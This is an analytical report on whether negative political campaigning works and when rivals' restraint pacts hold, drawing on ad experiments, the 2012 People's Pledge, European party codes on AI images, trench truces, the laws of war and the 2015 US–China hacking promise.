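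| Outcome | Findings | Average d | Adjusted d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the target | 31 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Opinion of the attacker | 40 | −0.37 | −0.21 |
| Opinion of the attacker relative to the target | 10 | −0.28 | −0.13 |
| Intention to vote for the attacker | 27 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Actual votes for the attacker | 16 | −0.14 | −0.04 |

Attacks made people think less of the target, but in 33 of 40 findings they also made people think less of the attacker. These two effects come from partly different studies, so subtracting one from the other does not give the net effect. The ten studies that compared the two candidates directly found no reliable advantage for either. Only 12 of the 43 findings on votes favoured the attacker. Lau and colleagues also looked for circumstances in which attacking works better and found almost none. For instance, challengers gained no more from attacking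 than incumbents did.

They conclude that attacks have no net effect on the vote, which is a little stronger than their numbers support. In an even race the standard deviation of a yes-or-no vote is 50 percentage points, so an effect size (d) of −0.02 means a loss of roughly one point. The standard error is 0.08, or about 4 points, so the true average could be anything from a loss of almost 9 points to a gain of almost 7. Many elections are decided by smaller margins. The evidence suggests that attacks don't routinely transform races, but it doesn't rule out an advantage of a point or two.

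Negative campaigns also slightly reduced trust in government (−0.07) and people's sense that they can influence politics (−0.04), but turnout did not fall overall. Mutual attacks therefore do shared harm, without which rivals would have no reason to make a pact. But much of that harm falls on the public, and the candidates may not take it into account.

### Negative and positive advertisements compared

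Newer experiments use real advertisements and far more people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people while the campaign was under way. In most weeks, each participant was randomly assigned to see one campaign advertisement, two campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. Across 59 comparisons, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate it was about by 0.05 points on average on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

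Coppock and colleagues conclude that attack and promotional advertisements work about equally well, and their favourability results support this. On voting intentions, attacks did 2.8 percentage points better, with a standard error of 1.6, so the data are compatible with either no difference or a substantial one. The favourability measure covers only the candidate the advertisement was about, so it would miss any backlash against an attacker.

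In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed a larger collection of experiments, 146 in all, that US campaigns had run through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 advertisements, all for the Democratic or left-leaning side, on more than 500,000 respondents. The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in 2018, and in 2020 by 1.2 points in races below the presidency and 0.8 in the presidential race. Research assistants coded each advertisement's tone and features such as anger, new facts and testimonials. Tone did not consistently predict which advertisements worked, and features that helped in one election often failed to help in another.

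The true effects of individual advertisements still varied in 2018, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, according to the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. Advertisements one standard deviation above and below the average therefore had effects of 3.7 and 0.9 points. A campaign with a strong attack and a weak positive advertisement would do better to run the attack, even if attacks have no advantage on average.

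Respondents answered right after watching, and Hewitt and colleagues estimate that effects outside a survey are about a hundredth as large. Kalla and Broockman examined 49 field experiments and found that in US general elections, contact from campaigns almost never persuades meaningful numbers of voters. Whichever of the two kinds of message Alvarez chooses will therefore have very little effect.

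### Ignore, rebut or hit back?

Brandt faces a different choice after the advertisements about unpaid taxes, and experiments on it have produced conflicting results. One experiment took 1,380 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, through several stages of an imaginary campaign. The opening attack hurt both candidates, but it hurt the target more. Replying with a positive advertisement helped the target recover, while replying with a negative one hurt the target more than the original attacker.

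Freedman, Wood and Lawton (1999), one of the experiments that Lau and colleagues pooled, found an effect in the same direction. Virginia voters judged contests between invented candidates, and candidates who responded to an attack did worse than those who stayed positive (d = −0.16).

Stephen Craig, Paulina Rippere and Marissa Grayson reached a more favourable conclusion about counterattacks. Adrien (2012), in *Negative political ads pack punch with voters who trust politicians, study shows*, describes their experiment, in which 278 undergraduates read mailings that attacked two fictional members of Congress. One mailing accused its target of helping himself to other people's money, and the other accused its target of losing touch with his district. Saying nothing was very risky, but a well-made counterattack could win back most or all of the lost support. Other replies could do the same,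 including a "counter image" that explains the candidate's character and restates his biography in a positive light.

According to The Alligator, a student newspaper in Florida, a denial worked best in Craig's research, raising the incumbent's vote share by 32.8 percent after the accusation about money and by 21 percent after the one about losing touch. Counterattacking came second, and was the best choice when the candidate couldn't deny the accusation because it was true. Gains this large are unlikely in a real race. The students knew almost nothing else about the candidates, so one mailing could largely determine their opinion and the next could reverse it.

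The Florida and Mechanical Turk experiments both showed that a positive reply can repair the damage. Their results differ on whether a counterattack can, perhaps because that depends so much on how good the counterattack is.

However, recovery and deterrence are separate aims. In the repeated game, Brandt's reply deters Alvarez only if it makes Alvarez worse off. A cheerful biography may win back Brandt's voters without giving Alvarez a reason to regret the attack. A rebuttal can achieve both aims if it exposes the accusation as false. *The Art of Rapid Response*, in Campaigns & Elections, describes a similar case, in which opponents attacked the New Hampshire Democrat Maggie Hassan over property tax on her family's home. Her campaign answered that the home belonged to the school where her husband was principal, and that the family had to live there. It used the error to discredit the whole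 advertisement, then turned to a positive message. The article is a strategist's account of a success, so it is better evidence of what consultants advise than of what works.

What people say about a counterattack may also differ from how they respond to it. Carraro and Castelli (2012), in *Just ignore or counterattack?*, showed participants a candidate who attacked systematically and an opponent who either hit back or talked only about policy. Participants openly condemned hitting back but spontaneously conformed more to the candidate who did it. In a second study, those who conformed more also gave that candidate better chances of winning. The result suggests that surveys asking whether people approve of counterattacks will understate their appeal, although conforming to a candidate is not the same as voting for one.

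### When a third candidate collects the votes

When one candidate attacks another, a third can gain some of the target's voters as well as voters who turn against the attacker. In *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari (2023) measured this spillover in the 2015 race for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, a town of about 55,000 people in southern Italy. One challenger let the researchers decide at random what his volunteers would say on the doorstep in each precinct. The volunteers presented his ideas in 18 precincts, criticised the incumbent in another 18, and did not call in 19.

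The other main challenger received 3.7 percentage points more in precincts where the volunteers criticised the incumbent than in those where they stayed positive, or 2.7 points more after adjusting for earlier voting patterns. The incumbent lost 0.4 points and the attacker 0.8, but both differences could easily be due to chance. With only 36 precincts to compare, modest losses would be hard to detect. The attacker finished a distant third, so some voters may also have turned against the incumbent and then picked the challenger with the better chance.

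To remove such tactical voting, Galasso and colleagues invented a town and hired actors to play its candidates, who had no party and equal standing in the polls. The 2,971 participants watched videos in which one challenger either presented his plans or blamed the incumbent for the town's problems. With two candidates, the challenger won 54 percent of the vote when he presented his plans, 46 percent when he attacked calmly and 32.5 percent when he attacked while shouting and pounding the table. With three candidates, attacking calmly cut his share from 29.4 to 17 percent. The other challenger's share rose from 35.9 to 53 percent, and the incumbent lost about 5 points, which could be chance.

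The backlash here was many times the average that Lau and colleagues found. Participants could not rely on party loyalty, could not abstain, and had seen the attacker do nothing except attack without provocation. An effect this large is therefore unlikely in a governor's race, but the uninvolved candidate gained in both experiments.

A milder example shows how this changes the incentive. Suppose an attack costs its target 4 points of the vote and the attacker 2. In a two-way race, the voters each side loses go to the other. If Costa is also running and stays out of the fight, assume that all of them go to Costa. The changes in vote share are then:

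| | Alvarez | Brandt | Costa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates, Alvarez attacks | +2 | −2 | |
| Two candidates, both attack | 0 | 0 | |
| Three candidates, Alvarez attacks | −2 | −4 | +6 |
| Three candidates, both attack | −6 | −6 | +12 |

With two candidates, attacking adds 2 points to Alvarez's share whatever Brandt does. With Costa as a third candidate, it subtracts 2 points, so a campaign that wants votes will not attack even if it ignores the future. In practice, some of the voters who leave Brandt would switch to Alvarez. If a fraction k of them do, the attack changes Alvarez's share by 4k − 2 points, which is a gain only if k is more than half.

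Candidates want votes in order to win, though, and an attack that loses them votes can still improve their chance of winning. Suppose Brandt has 46 votes, Alvarez 44 and Costa 10. If Alvarez attacks Brandt, both fall to 42 and Costa rises to 16. Alvarez has lost votes but is now level with Brandt. If the three start at 36, 34 and 30 instead, the same attack takes Brandt and Alvarez down to 32 each and puts Costa in front with 36. If Brandt then hits back, Costa leads with 42 to Brandt's 30 and Alvarez's 28. Nakaguma and Souza found this pattern in Brazil, where the two front-runners attacked each other less when the third candidate was strong.

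### Why attack if it gains so little?

Positive advertisements hardly move voters either, so a campaign gives up little by spending its money on attacks instead. This partly explains why campaigns attack even though they gain little from it. Campaigns also attack less than their reputation suggests. Lau and colleagues cite studies that put attacks at 30 to 40 percent of campaign messages.

Strategists nonetheless believe that attacks work especially well, and some of what they see supports this. Lau and colleagues quote a former New Mexico legislator who said you can watch an opponent's favourable ratings fall while the advertisement runs, which agrees with the evidence on how attacks affect their targets. The attacker's own losses are easier to miss, especially for staff watching the opponent's ratings.

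Polls are also too imprecise to correct the belief that attacks work. If a campaign polls 1,000 people before an attack and another 1,000 after it, the margin of error on the change is about 4.4 points in an even race. Reducing that to one point would require about 19,000 people in each poll. Staff therefore learn from memorable cases, and attack advertisements are somewhat easier to remember than positive ones. George H. W. Bush's victory in 1988 became the standard proof that attacks work, although research cited by Lau and colleagues found that he had caught up in the polls before the famous advertisements ran. Fewer people cite the 2005 race for governor of New Jersey, in which an advertisement quoting the Democratic candidate's ex-wife backfired and helped turn a close contest into an easy win for him.

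Carraro and Castelli's results and the Florida finding that silence is risky support fear of looking weak as an explanation. It explains replies much better than first strikes, since nobody looks weak for failing to answer an attack that hasn't happened. Media attention can explain first strikes, but publicity helps the attacker only if the message itself helps, and the experiments give little reason to think an attack is the better message to spread.

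Campaigns can also avoid some of the backlash by letting outside groups make the attacks. After the 2016 Democratic convention, 14 of the 15 advertisements from Priorities USA Action, an outside group supporting Hillary Clinton, attacked Donald Trump. Galasso and colleagues cite research in which attacks by independent groups caused less backlash than attacks by candidates. Coppock and colleagues found no reliable difference in how persuasive the two kinds of sponsor were, so the benefit to a candidate would come from avoiding blame.

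The belief that attacks work better seems to survive mainly because campaigns get weak feedback on whether it is true. The small stakes also help it survive. If an attack and a positive advertisement work about equally well, a campaign that wrongly prefers attacks loses almost nothing and suffers no defeat that would reveal its mistake.

Randomised testing could change this. Swayable tested advertisements in 20 percent of toss-up races for the US House in 2018 and 56 percent in 2022. It says in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it worked with the overwhelming majority of campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. Hewitt and colleagues calculate that a typical Senate campaign should spend 10 to 13 percent of its media budget on testing. But these tests measure how viewers respond within minutes, before the opponent has answered. A campaign that relies on them will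 get better at finding attacks that work without learning how much the counterattack will hurt it.

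## When have rivals' agreements to hold back lasted, and when have they collapsed?

Attacks may gain a campaign little, but Alvarez and Brandt can keep attacking if neither trusts the other to stop. An agreement helps only if both sides keep to it even when breaking it would help them in the short term. As in the repeated game, whether they do depends on how much breaking it would hurt them later. Four things affect this: whether the rivals can see a breach, whether a penalty follows, whether outsiders can break the deal, and whether the contest has a known end.

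### A fine for the candidate who benefits

In 2010, the US Supreme Court's Citizens United decision struck down limits on what corporations may spend on elections independently of the candidates. By January 2012, outside groups had spent millions of dollars on advertisements about that year's Massachusetts Senate race between the Republican incumbent, Scott Brown, and his Democratic challenger, Elizabeth Warren. The two candidates then signed the People's Pledge, which the local political blog Blue Mass Group (2012) printed in full.

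Brown and Warren couldn't bind outside groups by contract, so they agreed to penalise their own campaigns. If a group ran advertisements supporting Brown or attacking Warren, Brown's campaign had to give half their cost to a charity of Warren's choice. Warren's campaign accepted the same rule. Payment was due within three days of learning the advertisements' cost and sponsor. The rule covered television, radio and online advertising, including any by the candidates' own national and state parties. In a joint letter, Brown and Warren warned the groups that "your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help".

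Sitaraman (2014), in *Contracting Around Citizens United*, gives the fullest account of what happened next, though he has an interest in the story because he was Warren's policy director and senior counsel while the campaigns drafted the pledge. In March 2012 a small group ran online advertisements for Brown, whose campaign asked it to stop and paid $327 under the pledge. Later that month the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry lobby, ran advertisements backing Brown's position on the industry's tax benefits. Brown's campaign argued that the pledge didn't cover advertisements about issues, but it paid almost $35,000 anyway and agreed to treat them as covered from then on. Outside groups then ran no advertisements on television, radio or the internet for the rest of the campaign.

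Breaches of the pledge were easy to see because television stations keep public logs of who buys airtime, and groups often announce their advertisements to get credit for them. The pledge did not cover letters and phone calls to individual voters, which are harder to trace. In September 2012, Crossroads GPS, a group linked to the Republican strategist Karl Rove, paid for recorded phone calls about Warren after a sister group had decided against television advertisements in the state.

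The pressure group Common Cause, which urges candidates to sign such pledges, compared the race with three other expensive Senate races that year. According to Sitaraman, it found that outside groups accounted for 9 percent of spending in Massachusetts, against 62 percent in Virginia, 47 percent in Ohio and 64 percent in Wisconsin. In Massachusetts 36 percent of television advertisements were negative, against 84 percent in the other three states. But the states differ in other ways, and Brown and Warren raised so much money themselves that outside groups' share would have been smaller anyway. The timing is better evidence of the pledge's effect, because groups were buying advertisements before it, nearly all stopped after it, and Crossroads moved its money to a tactic just outside its terms.

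The fine alone can't explain this. Suppose a group spends A dollars on advertisements, each dollar is worth v dollars of the candidate's own advertising, and the fine is a share p of the cost. The candidate's net gain is then

(v − p)A.

If the fine is 50 percent of what an outside group spends, the candidate still gains unless an outside dollar is worth less than half a campaign dollar. In Sitaraman's example, a campaign has $2 million for advertising, an outside group spends another $1 million on its behalf, and the campaign pays a $500,000 fine. The campaign ends up with $2.5 million of helpful advertising instead of $2 million. A 100 percent fine would remove this gain, but it would also make sabotage more rewarding. A hostile group could run an advertisement praising Brown for an unpopular vote, and Brown would have to pay the fine.

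Sitaraman argues that the threat of bad publicity was the main reason to honor the pledge. A candidate who refused to pay a fine would have broken a promise only months after making it, with reporters and the opponent watching. Brown paid the first fine and then ran a radio advertisement taking credit for the pledge.

This also eases the problem of the fixed election day. Rivals can't punish an attack made in the last week, but voters still can when they cast their ballots. This protection is weaker when a candidate is losing badly and has little reputation left to protect, or when a breach comes on the final weekend and voters may not hear of it in time.

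An earlier pact in the same state had no such penalty. In 1996 Senator John Kerry and his challenger, Governor William Weld, agreed to spend no more than $6.9 million each, including at most $5 million on advertising. A few weeks before the vote, each accused the other of breaking the limit, and the pact collapsed.

### Why later candidates refused

Brown and Warren's agreement is odd if elections are close to zero-sum. According to Sitaraman, each may have expected the other to attract more outside money. Brown was a Republican in a Democratic state, and environmental groups were already attacking him. Warren was a prominent critic of Wall Street, and Crossroads GPS had already spent $1.12 million against her. They couldn't both be right about who would lose more votes to outside spending, but a pact only requires each side to believe that it would. The pact also gave both candidates some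 control over what voters heard, a benefit that isn't zero-sum.

Candidates are much less likely to agree when they know who is ahead. The pledge keeps out money that might help the underdog win, which gives the favourite a reason to offer it and the underdog a reason to refuse. Offering it can help a candidate even when the other is certain to refuse, because the other then has to explain the refusal to reporters.

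Brown lost the election. Hartman and Moody (2012), in *Outside money ban in Massachusetts Senate race is working*, had reported in July that consultants were wondering whether the ban had electoral drawbacks. The next year Gabriel Gomez, the Republican candidate for the state's other Senate seat, turned down the pledge, and GBH (2013), a Boston broadcaster, remarked that Brown might have lost re-election because he signed it. Gomez's Democratic opponent, Edward Markey, had signed a version for the primary. *Mass. Senate race*, a Christian Science Monitor article, describes how outside money paid for a wave of negative advertising in the general election. Massachusetts thus had one Senate race with a pledge and one without within about eight months, although the 2013 special election also differed in its candidates and timing.

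In 2014 Brown ran for the Senate again, in New Hampshire, and refused the kind of pledge he had signed two years earlier. Public Citizen criticized his refusal in *Secret, Outside Money Will Dominate NH Senate Contest*. Its *Pledge to Deter Outside Spending in Elections Made Strides in 2014* (2014) reports that dramatically more candidates proposed pledges that year. Few of their opponents accepted. By July, the leading candidates in Rhode Island had signed one of the few deals, according to WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014).

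Adding candidates makes the penalty harder to design. If a group attacks Brandt in a race with three candidates, both Alvarez and Costa may benefit, and somebody has to decide who pays. Five Democrats who sought a Massachusetts seat in the House of Representatives in 2013 tried to solve this. A candidate paid if the attacking group had endorsed them, but if the group had endorsed nobody, the candidates who benefited only had to post a notice on their websites for 24 hours. Sitaraman considers that penalty negligible, so a group that endorsed nobody could attack with almost no consequence for the candidates it helped.

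Restraint between candidates can also harm other people. Wachob (2015), in *The People's Pledge Gimmick*, calls the pledge bad for voters and notes that courts protect people's right to pool their money and speak about candidates. On this view, Brown and Warren agreed to discourage criticism that neither of them controlled. Their pledge did little to limit the candidates' own attacks.

### Party promises about AI images

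On 22 December 2024, two months before a federal election, six German parties signed a fairness agreement, *Vereinbarung zu einem fairen Bundestagswahlkampf* (2024). They were the Social Democrats, the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party, the Greens, the Free Democrats and the Left. They promised to put an unmistakable label on any AI-generated image, video or sound recording, and not to use deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings, to make competitors appear to say things they had not said. A party that noticed a breach was to raise it with the other party's managers, but the agreement set no penalty.

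Two parties in parliament did not sign. The left-wing populist Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance refused, as The Swiss Times reported in *Parties agree on fairness agreement for Bundestag elections* (2024). The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) took no part, and in the agreement the signatories ruled out any cooperation with it.

Kruschinski and Votta (2026), in *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*, measured what the parties then did, using 68,994 Facebook and Instagram posts by 37 parties from the last four weeks of the campaign. Detection software flagged possible AI images and videos, and trained coders checked them. The AfD used AI visuals in 7.0 percent of its posts, compared with 0.3 to about 1 percent for the signatories. Geise, Luther and colleagues (2025), in *A new face of political advertising?*, also found that the AfD used AI visuals significantly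 more than other parties on Instagram, often without a clear label.

The agreement may not explain the difference, because two parties that didn't sign it also used little AI. The Wagenknecht Alliance, which refused to sign, posted only one AI visual in 692 posts, and the Free Voters stayed below 1 percent. The signatories may have been cautious parties that would have used little AI anyway.

The signatories' record on labels is also poor. Major parties other than the AfD posted 267 AI visuals, of which 36.7 percent carried a label, even counting labels the platforms added. That left about 169 without one. At most 40 of the 267 came from the Wagenknecht Alliance and the Free Voters, so the signatories' accounts must have posted at least 129 unlabelled AI visuals. Many of these accounts belonged to local branches or individual candidates, whom the national leaderships may not have instructed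 or even told about the rule. Still, 36.7 percent is much higher than the AfD's 4.0 percent, so the promise may have had some effect.

Five Swiss parties signed a shorter code before the national election of 22 October 2023. Under the *KI-Kodex* (2023), which the Greens published, the parties must declare any use of AI in campaign images and recordings and must not use such material in negative campaigns. The code applies to the national parties, which promised to make their cantonal branches and candidates aware of it. Like the German agreement, it has no penalty for breaking it.

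The two largest parties on the right objected to the ban on negative uses. The Radical-Liberals called it "absurd" because Photoshop can produce the same effects, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss political parties agree to limit use of AI ahead of elections*. They instead adopted their own promise not to misuse AI. The Swiss People's Party made no commitment and argued that nobody can say exactly where negative campaigning begins. The objection has some force, since rivals must agree on what counts as a breach before they can agree on when to punish one. A fairness agreement that the Austrian party NEOS (2025) published is more precise. It bans false, misleading or demeaning AI material and gives examples, such as doctored videos that attribute false statements to a candidate.

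Six days before the Swiss vote, Andreas Glarner, a member of parliament for the People's Party, posted a deepfake of the Green politician Sibel Arslan that made her appear to contradict her own views. Glarner's party hadn't signed the code, so he broke no promise, but Arslan's party had agreed not to respond the same way. If a pact doesn't include the most likely attacker, its signatories may be the only ones holding back.

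Arslan went to court, and a judge quickly ordered Glarner to take the video down. Glarner had to pay almost 4,000 Swiss francs, as Swissinfo reported in *Swiss parliamentarian has to pay damages for fake video*. After the election, he also lost his parliamentary immunity over the video, as described in *Swiss politician loses immunity after publishing deepfake video*.

Signing a code doesn't guarantee restraint. The far-right alliance Identity and Democracy signed a code of conduct on AI before the June 2024 European elections and then used AI images in its campaign, as DFRLab found in *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024).

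Voters may do little to deter parties from breaking such codes, though Brown did fear them. In a US study, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, people disapproved of deceptive uses of AI but did not think significantly less of the party responsible, whether they were its supporters, its opponents or independents. The study was about deception, though, and voters might judge a party more harshly if it had publicly promised not to deceive.

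### Truces in the trenches

Opposing soldiers in the First World War sometimes held back without signing an agreement or even talking to each other. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Robert Axelrod explained these truces as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He used evidence that the sociologist Tony Ashworth had gathered from soldiers' diaries, letters and memoirs for *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980).

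After the Western Front settled into trenches in late 1914, the same small units faced each other for weeks at a time. In many sectors both sides stopped firing at mealtimes, and some of these pauses grew into lasting truces. Each side showed that it could do serious harm if the other broke the truce. Snipers shot at the same spot on a wall until they made a hole, showing they could have hit a man. When one side did cause casualties, the other often answered with two or three times as much fire. Neither side knew when the war would end, and soldiers who left a sector told their replacements about the understanding.

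The four features thus favoured restraint, except that outsiders could easily disturb it. Artillery crews sat far behind the lines and had less to fear from retaliation. In one episode Axelrod retells, German shells landed during a quiet spell, and a German soldier climbed up, shouted an apology and blamed the Prussian artillery. The British could see the breach but not who had ordered it, and the apology gave them a reason not to retaliate against the men opposite.

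Commanders on both sides wanted the fighting to continue. Orders to be more aggressive achieved little, because soldiers could obey them by firing at the usual time and place and missing. In Axelrod's account, the truces ended when headquarters ordered raids, in which groups of ten to two hundred men entered the enemy trench to kill or capture whoever was there. Soldiers couldn't fake a raid, because a real one produced prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed. Each raid also provoked revenge, and neither side could predict the next one.

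The truces lasted because the soldiers could see what the men opposite were doing. They ended when the commanders, who were the principals in this contest and had never wanted the restraint, found a way to monitor their own soldiers.

Andrew Gelman's *Methodology as Ideology* (2008) disputes that the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma. A soldier who fired exposed himself to danger and gained almost nothing from hitting one man on the other side. If so, holding back was the safest choice even without a threat of retaliation, and the puzzle is how the armies got anyone to shoot. Axelrod would reply that a weaker enemy made the next big battle less dangerous, but this benefit was small and shared with the whole army. The trenches are still good evidence that retaliation can keep a truce stable, but weaker evidence that it can overcome a strong temptation to attack.

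### Armies that follow the laws of war, and armies that don't

*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (James Morrow, 2007) examines how well states complied with treaties on the conduct of war in wars between states from 1900 to 1991. For each pair of opponents, Morrow rated each side's compliance in nine areas, including poison gas, aerial bombing, fighting at sea, prisoners of war and the treatment of civilians.

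A state's compliance closely followed its opponent's, and the link was stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Morrow interprets this to mean that treaties help rivals retaliate sensibly, because they define in advance what counts as a violation. Ratification by itself mainly affected democracies, which complied better when they had ratified. Autocracies behaved much the same whether or not they had ratified.

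States also kept some rules better than others. They complied best with the rules on poison gas and worst with those protecting civilians, and compliance with the rules on prisoners of war was also near the bottom. Using gas requires a decision by senior officials or commanders, whereas any frightened or angry soldier can shoot a prisoner. When individuals can break a rule against their government's wishes, the opponent can't tell one soldier's crime from a change of policy. It may then punish a state that was trying to comply, or ignore violations that the state ordered.

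The ratings cover each side's conduct over a whole war, so they have the same weakness as comparisons of two candidates' total attacks. A desperate war could make both sides behave badly even if neither was retaliating. This would not as easily explain why the two sides' conduct was more closely linked when both had ratified, though states that ratify the same treaties may also be alike in other ways.

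In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro argues that explanations based on reciprocity overlook the importance of the organisation that does the fighting. He compared three kinds of warfare that Britain and Germany both hoped to limit at the start of the Second World War: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. The two countries, their leaders and the war were the same in all three cases, but the results differed.

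Britain and Germany had both accepted a 1936 protocol that required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. On the first day of their war, a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning, against orders. Hitler responded by tightening the restrictions, but the German navy pressed to loosen them, and by August 1940 it was sinking ships without warning in a wide area around Britain. Limits on bombing lasted somewhat longer. Britain began bombing German industry in the Ruhr in May 1940, and by that autumn both air forces were hitting cities. Neither side used gas against the other on the battlefield during the war, although both had large stocks.

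Legro traces the difference to organisational culture, meaning the beliefs about how to fight that shape a service's plans, training and equipment. The German navy had built its plans around sinking merchant ships with submarines, which are very vulnerable when they surface to rescue passengers. The British navy thought mainly in terms of battleships and kept its submarines under restrictions after the Germans had begun to abandon their own restrictions. Britain's bomber force believed that bombing an enemy's homeland wins wars, while the German air force had prepared mostly to support armies. Neither country's army thought highly of gas, and officers had not trained properly for it or planned campaigns that depended on it.

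Leaders who delegate fighting may sincerely want restraint and still lose it, because their organisation has prepared only one way to fight and presents every accident as a reason to use it. A rival trying to predict what the other side will do should therefore study how the organisation has trained and equipped itself, as well as what its leaders promise. Delegation can also help restraint, as it did in the trenches, where soldiers were more restrained than their commanders.

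An AI agent's training, instructions and tools take the place of military culture. Suppose Alvarez signs a truce after spending a year building an agent that finds and places attack ads. Alvarez's campaign may have no other well-tested way to reach undecided voters, and the agent will keep proposing attack ads. Brandt would have more reason to trust the truce if Alvarez had built and tested an agent for positive ads.

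Legro's evidence comes from one war between two countries, and other explanations fit parts of it. Fear of retaliation in kind may have been enough to prevent the use of gas. A military service's culture also reflects its circumstances. Germany had too few battleships to challenge the British fleet, so its navy had good reason to rely on submarines whatever its officers believed. Legro's best evidence against a purely strategic account is that the services often wanted different things from their governments, even though both faced the same enemy.

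### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, US President Barack Obama and Chinese President Xi Jinping announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise still allowed ordinary spying on governments. Whether an intrusion broke the promise therefore depended on its purpose, which is harder to see than the intrusion. For example, a stolen aircraft design could go to an air force, a manufacturer or both.

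The number of known intrusions did fall. In *Redline Drawn*, the security company FireEye (2016) tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and found that successful break-ins had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, about a year before the promise. The possible causes FireEye gave were Xi's reorganisation of the military, his campaign against corruption, exposure by security companies, and US pressure. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in the weeks before the summit US officials made it known that they had sanctions ready.

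Xi may have made the promise because of the threat of sanctions, in which case the agreement depended on a penalty, much as the People's Pledge did. He may instead have already wanted to stop military units from stealing secrets for private profit, and so promised to end something he meant to end anyway. The intrusion totals can't distinguish between these explanations, and they may also miss intrusions by groups that had become better at hiding.

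Some attacks continued. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies since the announcement, starting the day after it. CrowdStrike had blocked the attempts, so it couldn't be sure what the hackers wanted to steal.

By 2018 US officials considered the promise broken. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, accused China of going well beyond the promise's limits. A month later the United States charged two men with a long campaign of theft from companies in at least a dozen countries, and prosecutors linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. Much of the work seemed to have moved from military units to this ministry and to contractors, which makes it easier for a government to deny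 that it knowingly supported anything. The two countries were also in a trade war by then. Because the United States was imposing tariffs for many reasons at once, China had less to gain from keeping this particular promise.

### What the cases have in common

| Agreement | Could rivals see a breach? | Penalty | Could outsiders break it? | Known end? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weld–Kerry spending limit, 1996 | Partly; each side disputed the other's accounts | None set | Yes | Yes | Collapsed weeks before the vote |
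| People's Pledge, 2012 | Yes, for advertising | Fine and bad publicity | Yes, but this triggered the fine | Yes | Held |
| Swiss AI code, 2023 | Partly; "negative" was undefined | None set | Yes | Yes | A non-signatory posted a deepfake |
| German AI labels, 2025 | Partly | None set | Yes | Yes | Most AI visuals carried no label |
| Trench truces | Yes, at once | Retaliation | Yes, artillery and commanders | No | Held until commanders ordered raids |
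| Limits on submarines, 1939 | Yes, though motives were unclear | Retaliation | To some extent | No | Collapsed within a year |
| No use of poison gas, 1939–45 | Yes | Retaliation | Hardly | No | Held |
| US–China promise, 2015 | Late, and purpose was unclear | Sanctions and criminal charges | Yes, contractors | No | Weakened within about three years |

In every agreement that held, breaches were visible and the rivals expected them to be punished. None of the three campaign agreements without a penalty clearly restrained anyone. Knowing when the contest would end did less damage to restraint than backward induction implies, at least in Massachusetts, where voters could still punish a breach. But restraint on gas held and restraint on submarine warfare collapsed, although the two cases look similar on all four features. The features help to explain when restraint is possible, but Legro's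 account of the military services explains more of what happened in those two cases.

Eight cases can't establish much more than this, particularly because they aren't a random sample. Rivals sign agreements when they expect to be able to keep them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this point about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states often comply because they mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

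Comparing contests with and without pacts can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 100 contests and pacts have no effect. Restraint is easy in 40 of the contests, and rivals hold back in 90 percent of those. It is hard in the other 60, and rivals hold back in only 20 percent. If rivals sign pacts in 30 of the easy contests and 10 of the hard ones, restraint lasts in 29 of the 40 contests with a pact, or 73 percent, and in 19 of the 60 without one, or 32 percent. The rate is more than twice as high with a pact only because rivals signed most of the pacts in contests where restraint was easy.

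Changes within a single contest are more convincing evidence, because the rivals stay the same. Outside groups in Massachusetts stopped buying advertisements once the pledge made them costly to their own candidate, and the trench truces ended once headquarters could check that attacks took place. The Massachusetts race was also a hard test of restraint, since it was the most expensive Senate race up to that time.

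The AI codes have no comparable evidence in their favour. A few months before the Swiss parties signed theirs, a survey reported in Swissinfo's *Swiss political parties, election campaigns and AI* found hardly any active use of AI among them. The Greens and Green Liberals used ChatGPT for research, the Social Democrats had run initial tests, and the Centre didn't use such programs. The Radical-Liberals had published an AI-generated campaign poster by July 2023, and in September they declined to sign the code.

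## What have campaigns done with AI, and did their rivals follow?

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which American campaigns spent large sums on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans and their allies accounted for most of them in every count from the first onwards. The Democrats' share shrank as the election approached, whereas it should have grown if campaigns answer attacks in kind.

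### A one-sided escalation

The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track election advertising, looked for AI in three ways. It followed news reports, searched for advertisements with an AI label, and had its staff check anything that looked artificial. Its first count, in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), found at least $19.7 million of spending, equal to about 1 percent of what congressional and gubernatorial campaigns had spent on advertising by then. Later totals were much higher:

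| Count | AI advertisements | Estimated spending | Share from Republican campaigns and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | Slightly less lopsided than in September |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% of advertisements, 83% of spending |
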